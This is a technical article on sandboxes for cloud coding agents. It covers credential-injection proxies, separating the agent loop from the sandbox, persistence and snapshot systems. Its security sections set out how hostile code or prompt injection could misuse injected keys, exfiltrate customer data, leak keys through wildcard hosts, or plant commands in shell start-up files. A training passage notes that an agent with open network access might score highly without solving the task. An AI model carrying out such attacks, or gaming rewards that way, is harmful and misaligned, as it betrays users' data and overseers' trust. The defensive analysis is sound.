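Vercel charged for injection at first, but its firewall reached the free plan on August 5 (Tuttle, 2026, *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*). In Claude Code, an individual can add network secrets to a personal environment, but on company plans only an organisation Owner can add them to a shared one. Companies that manage their own encryption keys can't save network secrets at all.

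### What an attacker can still take

Vercel told customers that even if an attacker compromises the agent, "there's nothing to exfiltrate". That is true of the key itself, barring the leaks described below. An attacker can't copy the key to another computer and keep using it after the sandbox is gone, which is a substantial improvement on keeping it in an environment variable.

While the sandbox runs, however, hostile code can use the key for anything the service permits. It could do little harm with a Stripe test key, but with a live key that has full permissions it could issue refunds or read customer records. The attacker usually wants those records more than the key, and the code can send them to any other host the sandbox can reach. One sample policy in Vercel's announcement injects a GitHub token for GitHub's domains and allows traffic to every other domain. An agent under that policy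 could download private code with the token and upload it anywhere.

Some requests have effects beyond the service that receives them. When Claude Code answers review comments on a pull request, Anthropic posts the replies from the developer's GitHub account, labeled as written by Claude Code. Some companies use tools that start a deployment when a certain comment appears, so a reply in one of their repositories could change live infrastructure even though the GitHub token never left Anthropic's servers.

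The key may also be available to more tasks than the developer intended. A network secret applies to every session in its environment, no matter who started it. If a team uses one environment for all its work, an agent fixing a typo in the documentation can make charges with the payment key. A separate environment for payment work would prevent this.

Wildcards can expose the key itself. Suppose a developer stores a secret for `*.amazonaws.com` because the team uses several services there. Amazon's customers can run their own web services under that domain, so an attacker could set one up and have the agent send it a request. The host would match the wildcard, so the proxy would send the attacker the key. OpenAI avoids this by accepting only exact host names for secrets in its sandboxes, as does Docker for custom secrets in the cloud. Anthropic allows wildcards in the full form for network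 secrets, but the shorter form for company users without an admin role accepts only a single exact host.

Even a legitimate service can return a key by accident, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, its local proxy searches replies for custom secrets, including several common encodings of them, and masks what it finds. Docker warns that this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might split the secret across two fields or send it over a WebSocket, a long-lived connection whose messages the proxy doesn't inspect.

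Finally, the sandbox may need a key of its own. When a customer hosts the sandbox for OpenAI's Agents API, a program called the executor connects the machine to OpenAI using an environment key. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent's code can read this key, so it restricts the key to connecting environments. A thief couldn't use it to run models at the customer's expense, but could presumably try to connect their own machine.

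### Requests that don't fit

Credential injection works best when a program sends its key unchanged in an HTTPS header. Many programs do something else with it.

Amazon's cloud services, for example, normally require signed requests. The program calculates a signature from its secret key and the contents of the request, then sends the signature rather than the key. If the program has only a placeholder for the key, the signature will be wrong, and the proxy can't fix it by swapping the real key into a header. For this kind of work, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation.

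Database drivers often use their own protocols instead of HTTPS, so a web proxy has no header to change. 21st's *Credential vaults*, documentation for a kit for building agents, tells developers to use ordinary environment variables for database drivers and for signing inside the sandbox. Any code in the sandbox can read those variables, which is especially risky for database passwords.

Proxies also differ in where they can insert a key in a web request. The proxy at Novita AI, a sandbox provider, replaces placeholders only in HTTPS headers and forwards request bodies and URL parameters unchanged. Anthropic's Managed Agents lets customers choose whether the proxy substitutes a secret in the header or the body.

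In Claude Code, the proxy never attaches a network secret to requests for the main public package registries, including npm's and PyPI's. A company that keeps private packages on npm's public registry therefore can't use a network secret to install them. Any service that needs a network secret must also accept connections from the internet, because the requests leave from Anthropic's network.

Some designs keep both the key and the signing outside the sandbox. Docker's local sandboxes can forward requests to an SSH agent, a program on the developer's computer that holds private keys and signs with them. Code in the sandbox can request a signature on a commit but can't read the key. Cloudflare's proxy runs code written by the customer, which could in principle calculate the signatures Amazon requires. In both cases, an attacker in the sandbox can still request signatures.

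### Limiting what the key can do

Since the agent can use an injected key, the key's permissions matter as much as where it is stored. With one of Stripe's restricted keys, the payment test could create charges but not read customer records. The key would also allow refunds, because a single permission covers both charges and refunds.

In its April article, Anthropic was wary of relying on narrow permissions, arguing that they assume there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. That is a good reason to keep even a limited token out of the sandbox. But injecting the key at the proxy relies on the same assumption, because an agent that can send requests through the proxy has exactly the permissions of the key. A more capable model may find a harmful use for those permissions without seeing the key. A developer therefore needs both injection,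 to keep the key from being stolen, and narrow permissions, to limit what an agent can do through the proxy.

If a key leaks despite the proxy, a short lifetime limits how long it can be used. On September 10, 2026, OpenAI added expiry dates for its project API keys and let administrators enforce a maximum lifetime. Cloudflare's system can also look up a different key for each sandbox, which makes it practical to issue a key for a single task and revoke it afterwards.

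Services differ in how quickly a replacement key takes effect. On Managed Agents and Cloudflare, running sandboxes use the new key on their next request. On OpenAI's Agents API, an existing sandbox keeps its old credential until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at the outside service or stop the running session, so after a suspected leak a developer has to revoke the credential and stop the session separately.

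The proxy can also restrict the requests themselves. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, from the security company Formal, argues that rules for whole hosts are often too coarse to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. HTTPS normally hides the details that finer rules would need, but a proxy that injects keys has already decrypted the request. On Cloudflare, a customer could write a rule that lets the test create charges but rejects refund requests. Claude Code's network secrets match only the host, so a key that can create charges can also issue refunds.

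Some sandboxes can also limit when a key is available. Vercel and Cloudflare let a customer change the rules while a sandbox runs, so an application can inject a GitHub token while it downloads code, then cut off the network before any untrusted code starts. In Docker's local sandboxes, a kit (a package of agent configuration) can declare a credential for the installation phase only, and the proxy stops injecting it before the agent launches. The payment job could use this for the registry key and keep the Stripe key available for the tests.

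Claude Code's setup script can't use network secrets, but a SessionStart hook, a script that runs after Claude Code launches, may be able to install the private library instead. By then the session has connected to the proxy, which should add the registry key to the hook's requests. Anthropic doesn't describe this use, and the drawback is that hooks run every time a session starts or resumes and don't benefit from the saved disk.

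Hiding the Stripe key from the tests can remove a useful safety check. Stripe's test keys begin with `sk_test_`, and a cautious team might have its tests stop if the key begins with anything else. Under injection, the tests receive only a placeholder, so this check can't catch a live key stored by mistake. Anthropic doesn't display a network secret after saving it, so a colleague can't inspect the key either. Before making any charges, the tests should request the account balance from Stripe and check the `livemode` field in the reply.

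## How the agent loop moved out of the sandbox in spring 2026

Anthropic built the first version of Claude Managed Agents with the agent loop, the session log and the sandbox in one container. This design exposed credentials and led to lost sessions, slow starts and faults that Anthropic's engineers couldn't diagnose.

### One container for everything

Running the agent loop inside the sandbox's container kept the system simple, because the loop could edit files directly through the operating system and Anthropic didn't have to design connections between services. But when a container failed, the whole session was lost, including the conversation. Borrowing an old analogy from server management, Anthropic says each container had become a "pet", a machine that somebody has to repair when it fails, rather than one of the "cattle", which anybody can replace.

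Hung containers were also hard to diagnose. Anthropic's engineers could watch a session only through its event stream, where a bug in the loop, a lost packet and an offline container all looked the same. To find out which had happened, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. But the container often held customer data too, so this approach, Anthropic writes, "essentially meant we lacked the ability to debug".

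The loop's design also relied on everything it worked on being in the same container. Customers who wanted Claude to use systems on their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's network or run the loop themselves.

### The calls between the parts

In the redesign that Anthropic described in April 2026, the loop, the log and the sandbox run separately. Five calls do most of the work:

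| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a named tool and returns the result as text |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the session's log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new loop for an existing session |

The loop now uses the sandbox like any other tool. It sends a name and some input and gets text back, so it works the same way whatever kind of machine runs the sandbox. One loop can also work with several sandboxes. Anthropic says it began with a single container partly because earlier models couldn't keep track of several environments and choose where to send each piece of work.

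The loop can also call `getEvents()` to read any part of the log, such as the few events before a test first failed, even after it has dropped those events from the model's input.

Separating the parts also lets Anthropic change the loop without touching the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its input, so Anthropic had the loop reset the model's context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary.

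Anthropic didn't invent the arrangement. In February, Chase (2026), writing for the agent-software company LangChain, had already compared running an agent inside a sandbox with using the sandbox as a remote tool. One benefit he listed for the remote tool was that the agent's logic is easier to update. On April 15, OpenAI announced the same split in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers who run the loop in their own application. OpenAI's Agents API followed in September.

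### If the sandbox dies

Suppose the agent has spent 40 minutes on the failing payment test. It has rewritten part of `charges.py` but hasn't pushed the change. During a test run, the sandbox runs out of memory and crashes.

In the one-container design, the loop and the log are lost too. The developer has to start the task over and pay for the model's work a second time.

With separate parts, the agent can recover:

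1. The loop has called `execute` with the test command and is waiting for the result. The call fails.
2. The loop records the failure with `emitEvent` and passes it to the model as a tool error.
3. The model asks to run the test again.
4. The loop calls `provision`, which creates a new container and clones the repository.
5. The model repeats its edit to `charges.py`, installs the private library if the recipe doesn't include it, and runs the test.

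The last step could easily go wrong because the new container has the code from GitHub, without the unpushed edit. The log still contains that edit, because the agent made it through a tool call, but the model has to detect that the file has changed back. If it only reruns the test, the test will fail again because of the original bug, and the model might treat its correct fix as wrong. Saving a copy of the disk or pushing more often would prevent this.

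OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* describes similar limits for sandboxes that customers run themselves. A replacement machine can use the old environment's ID, but it won't have the old files. If a lost connection kills a command, OpenAI doesn't restart it. The agent's turn may still finish normally after a tool fails this way, so OpenAI tells developers to check the tool results as well as the final response.

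### If the loop dies

Now suppose the sandbox is healthy, but the server running the loop crashes during the test. In the old design, the event stream would have gone quiet, and Anthropic's engineers would have had no good way to find out why. In the new design, recovery takes four steps:

1. The test can keep running, because the sandbox doesn't depend on the loop's server.
2. Anthropic's service starts a new loop with `wake`.
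3. The new loop calls `getSession` and reads the log.
4. It resumes from the last recorded event.

That event may be a request to run the test, with no result after it. The log then doesn't show whether the test finished, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the new loop would do. The loop could rerun the test, which is harmless for most tests, but this one makes a simulated charge, so a second run might leave two charges in Stripe's test records.

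If a command that issues a real refund runs twice, the customer might get the money twice. Stripe can recognise a repeated request if both requests carry the same label, called an idempotency key. A script that generates a new key on each run would still issue two refunds.

The same problem affects messages that a developer sends to the agent. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that its Agents API will recover pending input after a process crashes, and it advises developers to resend a message only after checking what happened.

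Anthropic's customers see these recoveries as changes in a session's status. Anthropic's *Session operations* uses "rescheduling" for a session that is retrying after a temporary error. If the retries run out, according to *Events*, the current turn ends, the session becomes idle and the developer can send a new prompt. A session also becomes idle when it completes its work, so the developer who closed the laptop can't tell from the idle status alone whether the test was fixed.

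The two designs compare as follows:

| Failure | One container | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox dies | The conversation and unpushed edits disappear | The conversation survives, but unpushed edits need redoing or restoring |
| Loop crashes | The session may hang, with no clear cause | A new loop continues from the log, and one command may run twice |
| Log storage fails | The session disappears with its container | A new loop has nothing to resume from |

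The log is now the part that engineers must not lose. It is easier to protect than a running container because databases routinely copy records to several machines. Engineers can also use the log to study a failed session without opening a shell in its sandbox. They still have to handle it as customer data, since it includes the contents of files the agent has read.

### The wait for the first word

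The redesign also made sessions respond sooner. Anthropic measures this as time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of the model's response. The wait fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed. Anthropic gives no times in seconds.

The April design saves time because not every session has to wait for a container. The loop calls the model as soon as it has read the pending events from the log, and creates a container only when the model needs one. Slow sessions improved more, which fits this explanation, because a large repository or a busy server could delay a container for a long time. But Anthropic doesn't break the figures down.

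A job that needs a sandbox gains less than these percentages suggest. Suppose the payment job's sandbox takes 20 seconds to prepare, and the model takes five seconds to choose its first command:

| When the sandbox starts | Model starts | First command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | After 20 seconds | After 25 seconds |
| When the model first needs it | Immediately | After 25 seconds |
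| At the same time as the model | Immediately | After 20 seconds |

Creating the sandbox on demand lets the developer see the model's first sentence sooner, but the test starts no sooner. Anthropic has since moved towards starting the sandbox and the model together. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the sandbox started in parallel with the model's reasoning and that sessions that never ran a tool skipped the container. By November, according to Anthropic's *Start a session*, the sandbox started as soon as the session existed, even if the developer hadn't yet sent a task. The first command can therefore run sooner, but Anthropic presumably now prepares some sandboxes that nobody uses.

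### Cursor's move to Temporal

Cursor's first cloud agents were vulnerable in a different way, because an agent's loop could fail if the worker machine running it failed. Each worker picked up agents and ran their loops until they finished, roughly as an agent runs on a laptop. In *What we’ve learned building cloud agents* (May 2026), Ma wrote that Cursor's early beta "often operated at one 9 of reliability".

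Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines. One nine means 90%, two nines 99% and three nines 99.9%. Ma doesn't say what Cursor was measuring. If it was the share of runs that finished, about one in ten failed, and if it was uptime, the service was down for almost two and a half hours a day.

Long tasks can often fail even when each step is very reliable. If every step succeeds 99.9% of the time and any failure ends the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Allowing one retry per step would raise it to about 99.99% if the two attempts failed independently, but they often don't, because a model provider's outage may continue through a quick retry. The system therefore needs to be able to save its progress and wait.

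Cursor moved its agent loop to Temporal, a system for running programs that must survive machine failures. Temporal saves the result of each completed step. If a machine fails, another reruns the program from the beginning, using the saved results instead of repeating those steps, until it reaches the point of failure. Ma credits the migration alone with raising Cursor's reliability above 99%, which means it removed roughly nine in ten failures. Runs can now continue for days or weeks, despite brief model outages and replaced machines.

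Temporal handles more than 50 million actions a day for Cursor, across more than 7 million workflows. These figures show that the design works at a large scale, though they don't measure reliability. If both figures cover the same day, a workflow averages about seven actions. Cursor used to keep one "eternal" workflow per agent, but now uses several shorter ones that each end after a single task. This makes upgrades easier, because Temporal can replay a program only if the code still matches the saved steps, and a short workflow usually finishes before the code changes.

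Retries also affect what users see. If a step fails after the model has written half a paragraph, the retry may begin with different words. Cursor's apps can detect this and replace the partial text on the screen with the new version.

Like Anthropic, Cursor now keeps the loop, the machine and the conversation separate. A subagent, which another agent starts to do part of a job, can run on a different kind of machine from the agent that started it and keep running after that agent stops. Ma's reliability figure is better evidence for saving each step than for moving the loop out of the sandbox, since he doesn't say whether the old workers ran on the same machine as the agents' commands.

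A reliable agent can still do poor work. According to Ma, the biggest factor in the quality of a cloud agent's output is whether it has a complete development environment. When something is missing, the agent often produces slightly worse work instead of an error message, and developers may blame the model. In the payment job, the agent can't fix the test properly if the private library never installed, even if its loop survives every crash.

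### Sandboxes for training

Training a model to work as an agent takes far more sandboxes than most products need. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Twelve production training jobs processed more than 80 million attempts.

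Reflection also keeps the loop outside the sandbox. Worker programs run the loop, GPU servers run the model, and a separate service provides sandboxes for training, evaluations and synthetic data generation. Reflection can therefore scale each part independently.

A request for a new sandbox goes to a gateway, which chooses a cluster, a group of machines under common management. If that cluster rejects the request, the gateway can try another. The gateway's reply includes the sandbox's identity and its cluster's address, and later commands go straight to the cluster. The gateway keeps no session state, so its failure shouldn't interrupt sandboxes that are already running. Reflection needed several clusters because it was creating sandboxes faster than one cluster's management software could handle.

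The gateway tends to send repeated attempts at one task to the same clusters, which may already have the right software image (the packaged files a sandbox starts from). Reflection says it hasn't established that this improves image reuse. Reflection also fetches parts of an image only when a program needs them, which shortens start-up but can slow some later commands.

Reflection at first isolated its sandboxes only with gVisor. Some complex tasks, including some that used several containers, ran into compatibility limits and subtle bugs, so the company moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which runs containers inside microVMs. A separate component applies the network rules in both cases. Reflection restricts network access partly because an agent with an open connection might earn a high score without solving the task.

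Recovery is less demanding in training than in a product because a training job can often discard a broken attempt and make another, while the developer wants one particular payment test fixed. When a large fault took down several racks of machines during one run, Reflection lost about 7% of the task groups in a batch and considered this acceptable.

If the training software recorded a sandbox failure as a failed solution, it would penalise the model for a hardware fault. Reflection's service returns structured details of each failure to the worker, which should make it possible to tell the two apart. The company doesn't explain how it scores attempts in which the sandbox fails.

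### The case for one container

Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* favours separation but also describes its drawbacks. With everything in one container, there is one filesystem and one lifetime to manage, and existing agent software works unchanged. When Luzzardi's company, Mendral, moved the loop out, it had to add a workflow system similar to Temporal so that sessions could survive software updates. It also needed a sandbox provider that could resume a suspended machine in 25 milliseconds, because a normal start took seconds.

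Files caused the most trouble. Programs like Claude Code keep memories and skills (instructions that the agent reads when it needs them) as ordinary files. A disposable sandbox would lose any new memories, and colleagues in separate sandboxes wouldn't share them. Mendral put memories and skills in a database. Its loop still offers the model a single tool for reading files and sends each request to the database or the sandbox depending on the file's path.

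The agent's shell doesn't go through that tool. If the agent runs `grep` on the skills folder, the command searches the sandbox's disk, where the folder doesn't exist. Mendral instructs the model not to do this and checks shell commands for the relevant paths, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure fully prevents it. Separate tools for memory would avoid the problem, but Luzzardi argues that extra tools make models less reliable, especially models that have probably been trained on the usual file tools. Luzzardi offers no measurements of this effect.

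Running the loop outside the sandbox also adds a network trip to every command. TrueFoundry, a vendor that runs its own loop this way, lists the extra trip as a drawback. The delay is probably small for most coding tasks. At 20 milliseconds per trip, 500 commands would take ten seconds longer.

For some customers, the stored log is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that because the service stores conversation history, sandbox state and outputs, its standard version isn't eligible for zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's data. The service also can't come under the agreement that US health-privacy law requires for patient records. OpenAI's *Agents API* says that the API doesn't support zero data retention either, even when the sandbox runs on the customer's own machine.

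OpenAI calls the shared arrangement convenient for prototypes, but some finished products use it too. Claude Code's cloud sessions still run the loop inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says that the terminal, desktop and cloud versions all wrap the same program, and keeping the loop beside the files lets that program work much as it does on a laptop. The program can also handle some failures from inside the machine, because it retries temporary model errors up to ten times. The session log is on Anthropic's servers, so the conversation is still there after the machine is gone. Moving the log therefore provides much of the protection against losing a session, whether or not the loop moves too.

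Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) agrees that an agent in a container loses its session if the container crashes, but suggests saving and restoring an entire microVM instead. This works well for planned pauses. After a crash, however, the machine can return only to its last saved copy, whereas with a log of every event, the agent loses at most the step in progress.

For a ten-minute fix to a payment test, one container may be enough, because a failure loses little work and the developer can start again. The case for running the agent loop outside the sandbox is stronger when a task runs for hours, waits for reviewers or needs several sandboxes.

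The published results don't show how much moving the loop out of the sandbox helps. Anthropic and Cursor each compare a new system with their own old one. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, reports that the service raised success on file-generation tasks by up to ten percentage points, but over a standard prompting loop rather than the same loop inside a container. OpenAI quotes a customer, Ciridae, whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API, but Ciridae also gained OpenAI's support for subagents. None of the three companies has published a fair test, which would give the same model and tasks to both designs, shut down machines at random, and compare the number of tasks completed, the time taken and the cost.

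## What survives the task, from throwaway to resumable machines

If the session log is stored outside the sandbox, the developer can continue the conversation after the provider deletes the machine. But installed libraries, edited files and running programs disappear with the machine unless the provider saves them separately. Most providers save some of these, for anything from a few hours to months, so a developer can learn little from the label "ephemeral" about what will still exist the next day.

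### Layers of state

In the payment job, the lowest layer is the base image, which contains the operating system and common tools. The next layer is the cached setup, a copy of the disk that the provider makes after the setup script installs the project's libraries. The working disk adds whatever the agent has changed since then, and memory holds the running programs, such as a test database. The conversation and the pushed code are usually stored on other machines.

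Providers update the base image when they choose. Pushed code stays on GitHub until someone with access to the repository removes it. The layers in between vary much more:

| Layer | Codex (April–October 2026) | Claude Code (November 2026) | Docker cloud sandbox (November 2026) | Mistral Vibe (June–December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached setup | Expires within 12 hours; users can reset it | Expires after about 7 days; editing the setup script or allowed hosts rebuilds it | None documented; the kit supplies the tools | None; the agent installs what it needs |
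| Working disk | Each new task gets a fresh one | Survives a pause, until Anthropic reclaims the machine | Lasts until the user or a timer deletes it | Mistral deletes it when the session ends |
| Memory and processes | New tasks start without any | No guarantee after a pause; gone once Anthropic reclaims the machine | End when the sandbox stops | End with the session |
| Conversation | Users could archive it but found no way to delete it | Users can delete it; otherwise the account's retention rules apply | Probably on the working disk | Stays readable under the plan's retention policy |

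The Codex column covers the product before and after its relaunch. The 12-hour cache limit comes from OpenAI's April documentation and may no longer apply. On September 30, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) announced reusable environments with the repository, dependencies, scripts and settings already in place. Developers now publish an environment, and each new task starts in its own workspace made from it, according to CodeReport Global.

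Docker leaves most of the decisions to the user. According to Docker's *Sandboxes*, the user sets a timer of 1 to 24 hours and chooses whether the sandbox stops or deletes itself when the time runs out. In some cases it can restart instead. Stopping keeps the files but ends every process, and resuming resets the timer to its full length. An account can store 50 sandboxes by default, including stopped ones.

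Mistral gives the user less choice. In June, Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* set a maximum of 24 hours per session and three hours waiting for a reply. Users couldn't stop a session themselves. After the sandbox is gone, they can read the session's history but can't resume it, so a developer who answers the agent's question after four hours has to start a new session.

### After a Claude Code environment expires

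If an idle Claude Code machine is paused, the developer's next message resumes it with its files. If Anthropic has already reclaimed the machine, the session continues on a new one. Anthropic doesn't say how long it keeps paused machines.

Besides the conversation, Claude Code keeps track of MCP tasks that are still running on a connector. It also tells the model which shell commands and subagents stopped with the old machine and which of those subagents it can resume, so the developer can ask Claude to resume them. The developer has to reschedule any tasks they scheduled within the session. Edited files aren't on Anthropic's list, and cloud sessions start from a clone of the repository, so it's safest to assume that anything the agent hadn't pushed is gone.

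A session can easily expire by accident because it counts as inactive while it waits for someone to approve a connector's tool call. If the approval request arrives after the developer has gone home, the session can lose its machine.

When Anthropic restores a paused machine, Claude Code rereads the environment's variables but doesn't rerun the setup script. If a colleague changed both while it was paused, the session continues with the new variables and the old packages.

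### The case for keeping the machine

Mackey (January 2026) declared in *Code And Let Live* that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete" as he introduced Sprites, a product of the hosting company Fly.io. A Sprite is a Linux machine that starts in a second or two, sleeps when nobody uses it, and keeps its files until its owner deletes it. In his demonstration, Mackey installs a program, saves a checkpoint, imagines that he has wrecked the machine, and restores it from the checkpoint in about a second.

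His main complaint is that agents reinstall every package for each pull request, when a developer wouldn't set up a new computer for each new branch. Teams also create storage buckets and databases outside the sandbox only because they can't rely on files inside it to persist. An agent whose machine survives can keep monitoring the program it wrote, read the errors that users run into, and fix them.

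Mackey also guesses that 99% of sandboxed agent runs need less than 15 minutes, which weakens his case, because a 15-minute task rarely needs a machine that lasts for months. But his guess may partly reflect the time limits he is complaining about, since people don't give a long job to a machine that will stop halfway. Tasks have also grown longer, and by September OpenAI was describing agents that run for days and save intermediate results. OpenAI had agreed in June to buy Ona, which provides persistent cloud environments, and Landgraf writes in *Ona is joining OpenAI* that the deal closed on August 10.

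Cognition says that because agents face long waits for tests and reviewers, they need to start quickly, suspend without losing state, and catch up on what happened while they were suspended. Restoring a machine only brings back its state from before the suspension, so the control plane has to deliver any review comments that arrived in the meantime.

Cognition accepts that an agent doing bounded work, such as upgrading a dependency, can finish in one pass and exit. But it goes too far in saying that nobody can save a container's full state and restore it later. The Linux tool CRIU saves running processes to disk, and *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Podman, a common container program, among the systems that can checkpoint both files and processes. Doing this reliably for any program an agent might start is harder, which may be what Cognition means.

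Cortex, which builds a system for running coding agents, first considered destroying each sandbox when its task was complete. But according to Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes*, it was hard to tell when a task was complete. An agent that has stopped to ask a question looks finished, and a large migration might take 11 days. Cortex notes that disposal worked for Stripe, which had designed its coding agents to finish each task in one go.

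Rebuilding can also take longer than the task. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer with an Elixir project reported that setup took 13 minutes or more, mostly to prepare a code-analysis tool. Even with Codex's cache, changing a few lines took 15 minutes. The developer didn't know why the cache hadn't helped. One possible reason is that the cache expires after 12 hours, so anyone who starts one task a day repeats the full setup every time.

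### The case for throwing it away

Files kept to help the next task can also harm it. In Codex, for example, everyone with access to a Business or Enterprise customer's environment shares one cache. Codex builds the cache by cloning the default branch, running the setup script and saving the result, so anything the script leaves on the disk ends up in colleagues' tasks. An agent's edits shouldn't, because Codex saves the cache before the agent starts.

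Suppose the script writes the private registry's key into a configuration file for the package manager. Codex removes its stored secrets before the agent starts, but not files that the script created. The file goes into the shared cache, where every colleague's agent can read the key for up to 12 hours. A secret that a developer saved for the agent in `~/.bashrc`, the shell's start-up file, would also end up in the cache. A malicious package installed by the script would spread in the same way.

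OpenAI clears the cache automatically when someone changes the scripts, variables or secrets, so replacing the leaked key in Codex's settings also removes the old file. An incompatible change in the repository doesn't clear the cache. Someone has to press a reset button, and the whole team then waits for a new setup. For smaller changes, a team can write a maintenance script that updates the dependencies each time Codex starts from the cache.

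Old state can also stay in use without anyone noticing. In *How to force the cloud agent environment to rebuild from scratch*, a Cursor user reported that agents kept starting from the old snapshot after the files that define the environment had changed. Cursor acknowledged the problem and said that changing the Dockerfile, the recipe for the image, triggered a rebuild, but changing a file that the Dockerfile copies in did not. Cursor has since replaced this system.

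A machine that lasts from task to task carries more risk than a cache of the setup. If a prompt injection gets the agent to add a command to a shell start-up file, the command will run during every later task on that machine. On a disposable machine, the command disappears with the sandbox. Persistent machines also tend to collect logins. When Willison tried Sprites, Claude Code signed in to his Anthropic account on the first run, and he returned to the same machine on later visits. That is convenient, but the login is presumably still there when a later agent reads hostile text.

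Leftover software can mislead an honest agent too. Suppose an agent installs a missing library by hand on Monday and forgets to list it as a project dependency. On Tuesday the payment test passes on the same machine, then fails on the company's build server, which starts clean.

Mistral advises users to treat its sandbox like a continuous-integration job, using test credentials and keeping the branch as the lasting result. Sprites take the opposite approach and keep the machine so that it can be resumed. In April, Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy that rates new technologies, placed Sprites under "Assess" and pointed to the ability to roll back a whole environment. Restoring a checkpoint from before a problem began removes leftovers as well as a fresh machine would, but only if someone notices the problem and knows when it began.

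For most coding tasks, the better compromise is to save the setup and discard the task's own changes once the agent has pushed them. Codex and Claude Code already work roughly this way. Saving the setup avoids reinstalling packages, which accounts for much of the wasted time, and discarding the changes removes the riskiest leftovers, which come from what the agent did after setup.

### Inside a microVM snapshot

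A microVM's state has three parts. Cortex's system runs on Firecracker and saves them as follows:

1. It pauses the machine, so that all three parts come from the same moment.
2. Firecracker writes the state of the processor and the simulated devices to a small file. This includes the exact instruction each processor had reached.
3. Firecracker writes the memory to a second file.
4. Cortex saves the disk, stores everything together and destroys the microVM, which frees the server for other work.

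To resume, Cortex loads the parts into a new microVM, and the programs continue from the next instruction.

In its simplest form, this could take 144 GiB per snapshot for a sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk. But most of the disk is the same operating system and tools that every other sandbox started with. Cortex therefore divides the disk into 16 MiB chunks and names each one by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Identical chunks have the same hash, so Cortex stores them once and records the snapshot as a list of hashes.

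When a sandbox first writes to a shared chunk, Cortex gives it a private copy and leaves the original unchanged, a technique called copy-on-write. A 128 GiB disk has 8,192 chunks of 16 MiB each. If an agent changes 20 of them, the snapshot adds at most 320 MiB, or about 0.2% of the disk. Cortex treats memory in much the same way, with chunks of 512 KiB. When a sandbox resumes, Cortex fetches chunks only as programs need them, so the wait depends on what the agent uses rather than on the machine's size.

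Many services save only the disk, which is simpler but can leave running processes inconsistent with the files on it. Suppose the agent edits `charges.py`, starts a local payment server to try the edit, decides the edit was wrong and restores the old file. The server still has the edited code in memory, so the next test passes against code that is no longer on the disk. Restoring only the process causes the reverse problem, because the files have changed since the program last read them.

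Without a snapshot of the processes, restoring their earlier state requires restarting them and repeating every command. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 14.2 seconds per restore for one coding agent. Copying the files took 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating its commands took the rest.

### Faster copies

A slow snapshot is fine for an agent that pauses once a night. Tree search needs fast snapshots because the agent saves and restores its state constantly as it tries several possible next steps, scores the results, and resumes from the most promising state.

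Dong and colleagues found that one step of such a search changed, on average, about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves only these changes. For files, it freezes the disk layer that the agent has been writing to and adds an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For processes, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent in memory and makes new copies with `fork`, a Linux operation in which two processes share memory until one writes to it. It also saves a slower copy with CRIU, in case it has to drop the frozen one. When it restores a state, it switches the files before resuming the process.

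The team compared DeltaBox with two sandboxes based on virtual machines, running all three on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs:

| System | Saving a state | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the model, so the 11 ms save doesn't delay the agent. If the frozen copy is gone, restoring takes 9.29 ms. Managing state took 39–51% of total time on the baselines and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The same method can start up to 64 copies of one prepared agent for training, at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each.

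These gains are large for search and training but hardly matter for a payment test that pauses overnight, since no developer will notice the difference between 2 and 425 milliseconds. The fastest restore also relies on keeping a frozen process in the server's memory, but providers pause idle machines to free that memory.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the first start instead. The researchers began by measuring how long Python scripts take to start with existing methods. A sandbox that had to download an image with three large packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready. With the packages already on disk, importing one of them took 1.00 to 7.28 seconds, depending on the package and whether Python had compiled it in advance. Restoring a snapshot with the package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

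One snapshot can't hold every package, because a larger snapshot takes longer to restore. The researchers estimate the start-up time as:

start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (snapshot size in MB) + time to import missing packages

By this formula, a 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds to restore and a 1,000 MB one about 3.4 seconds. Readie uses roughly 15,000 scripts to choose a set of small snapshots that together cover most requests within a storage limit. For each new script, it picks the snapshot with the lowest expected time, clones a container from it, runs the code and destroys the container. Compared with existing approaches under the same storage limit, it cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

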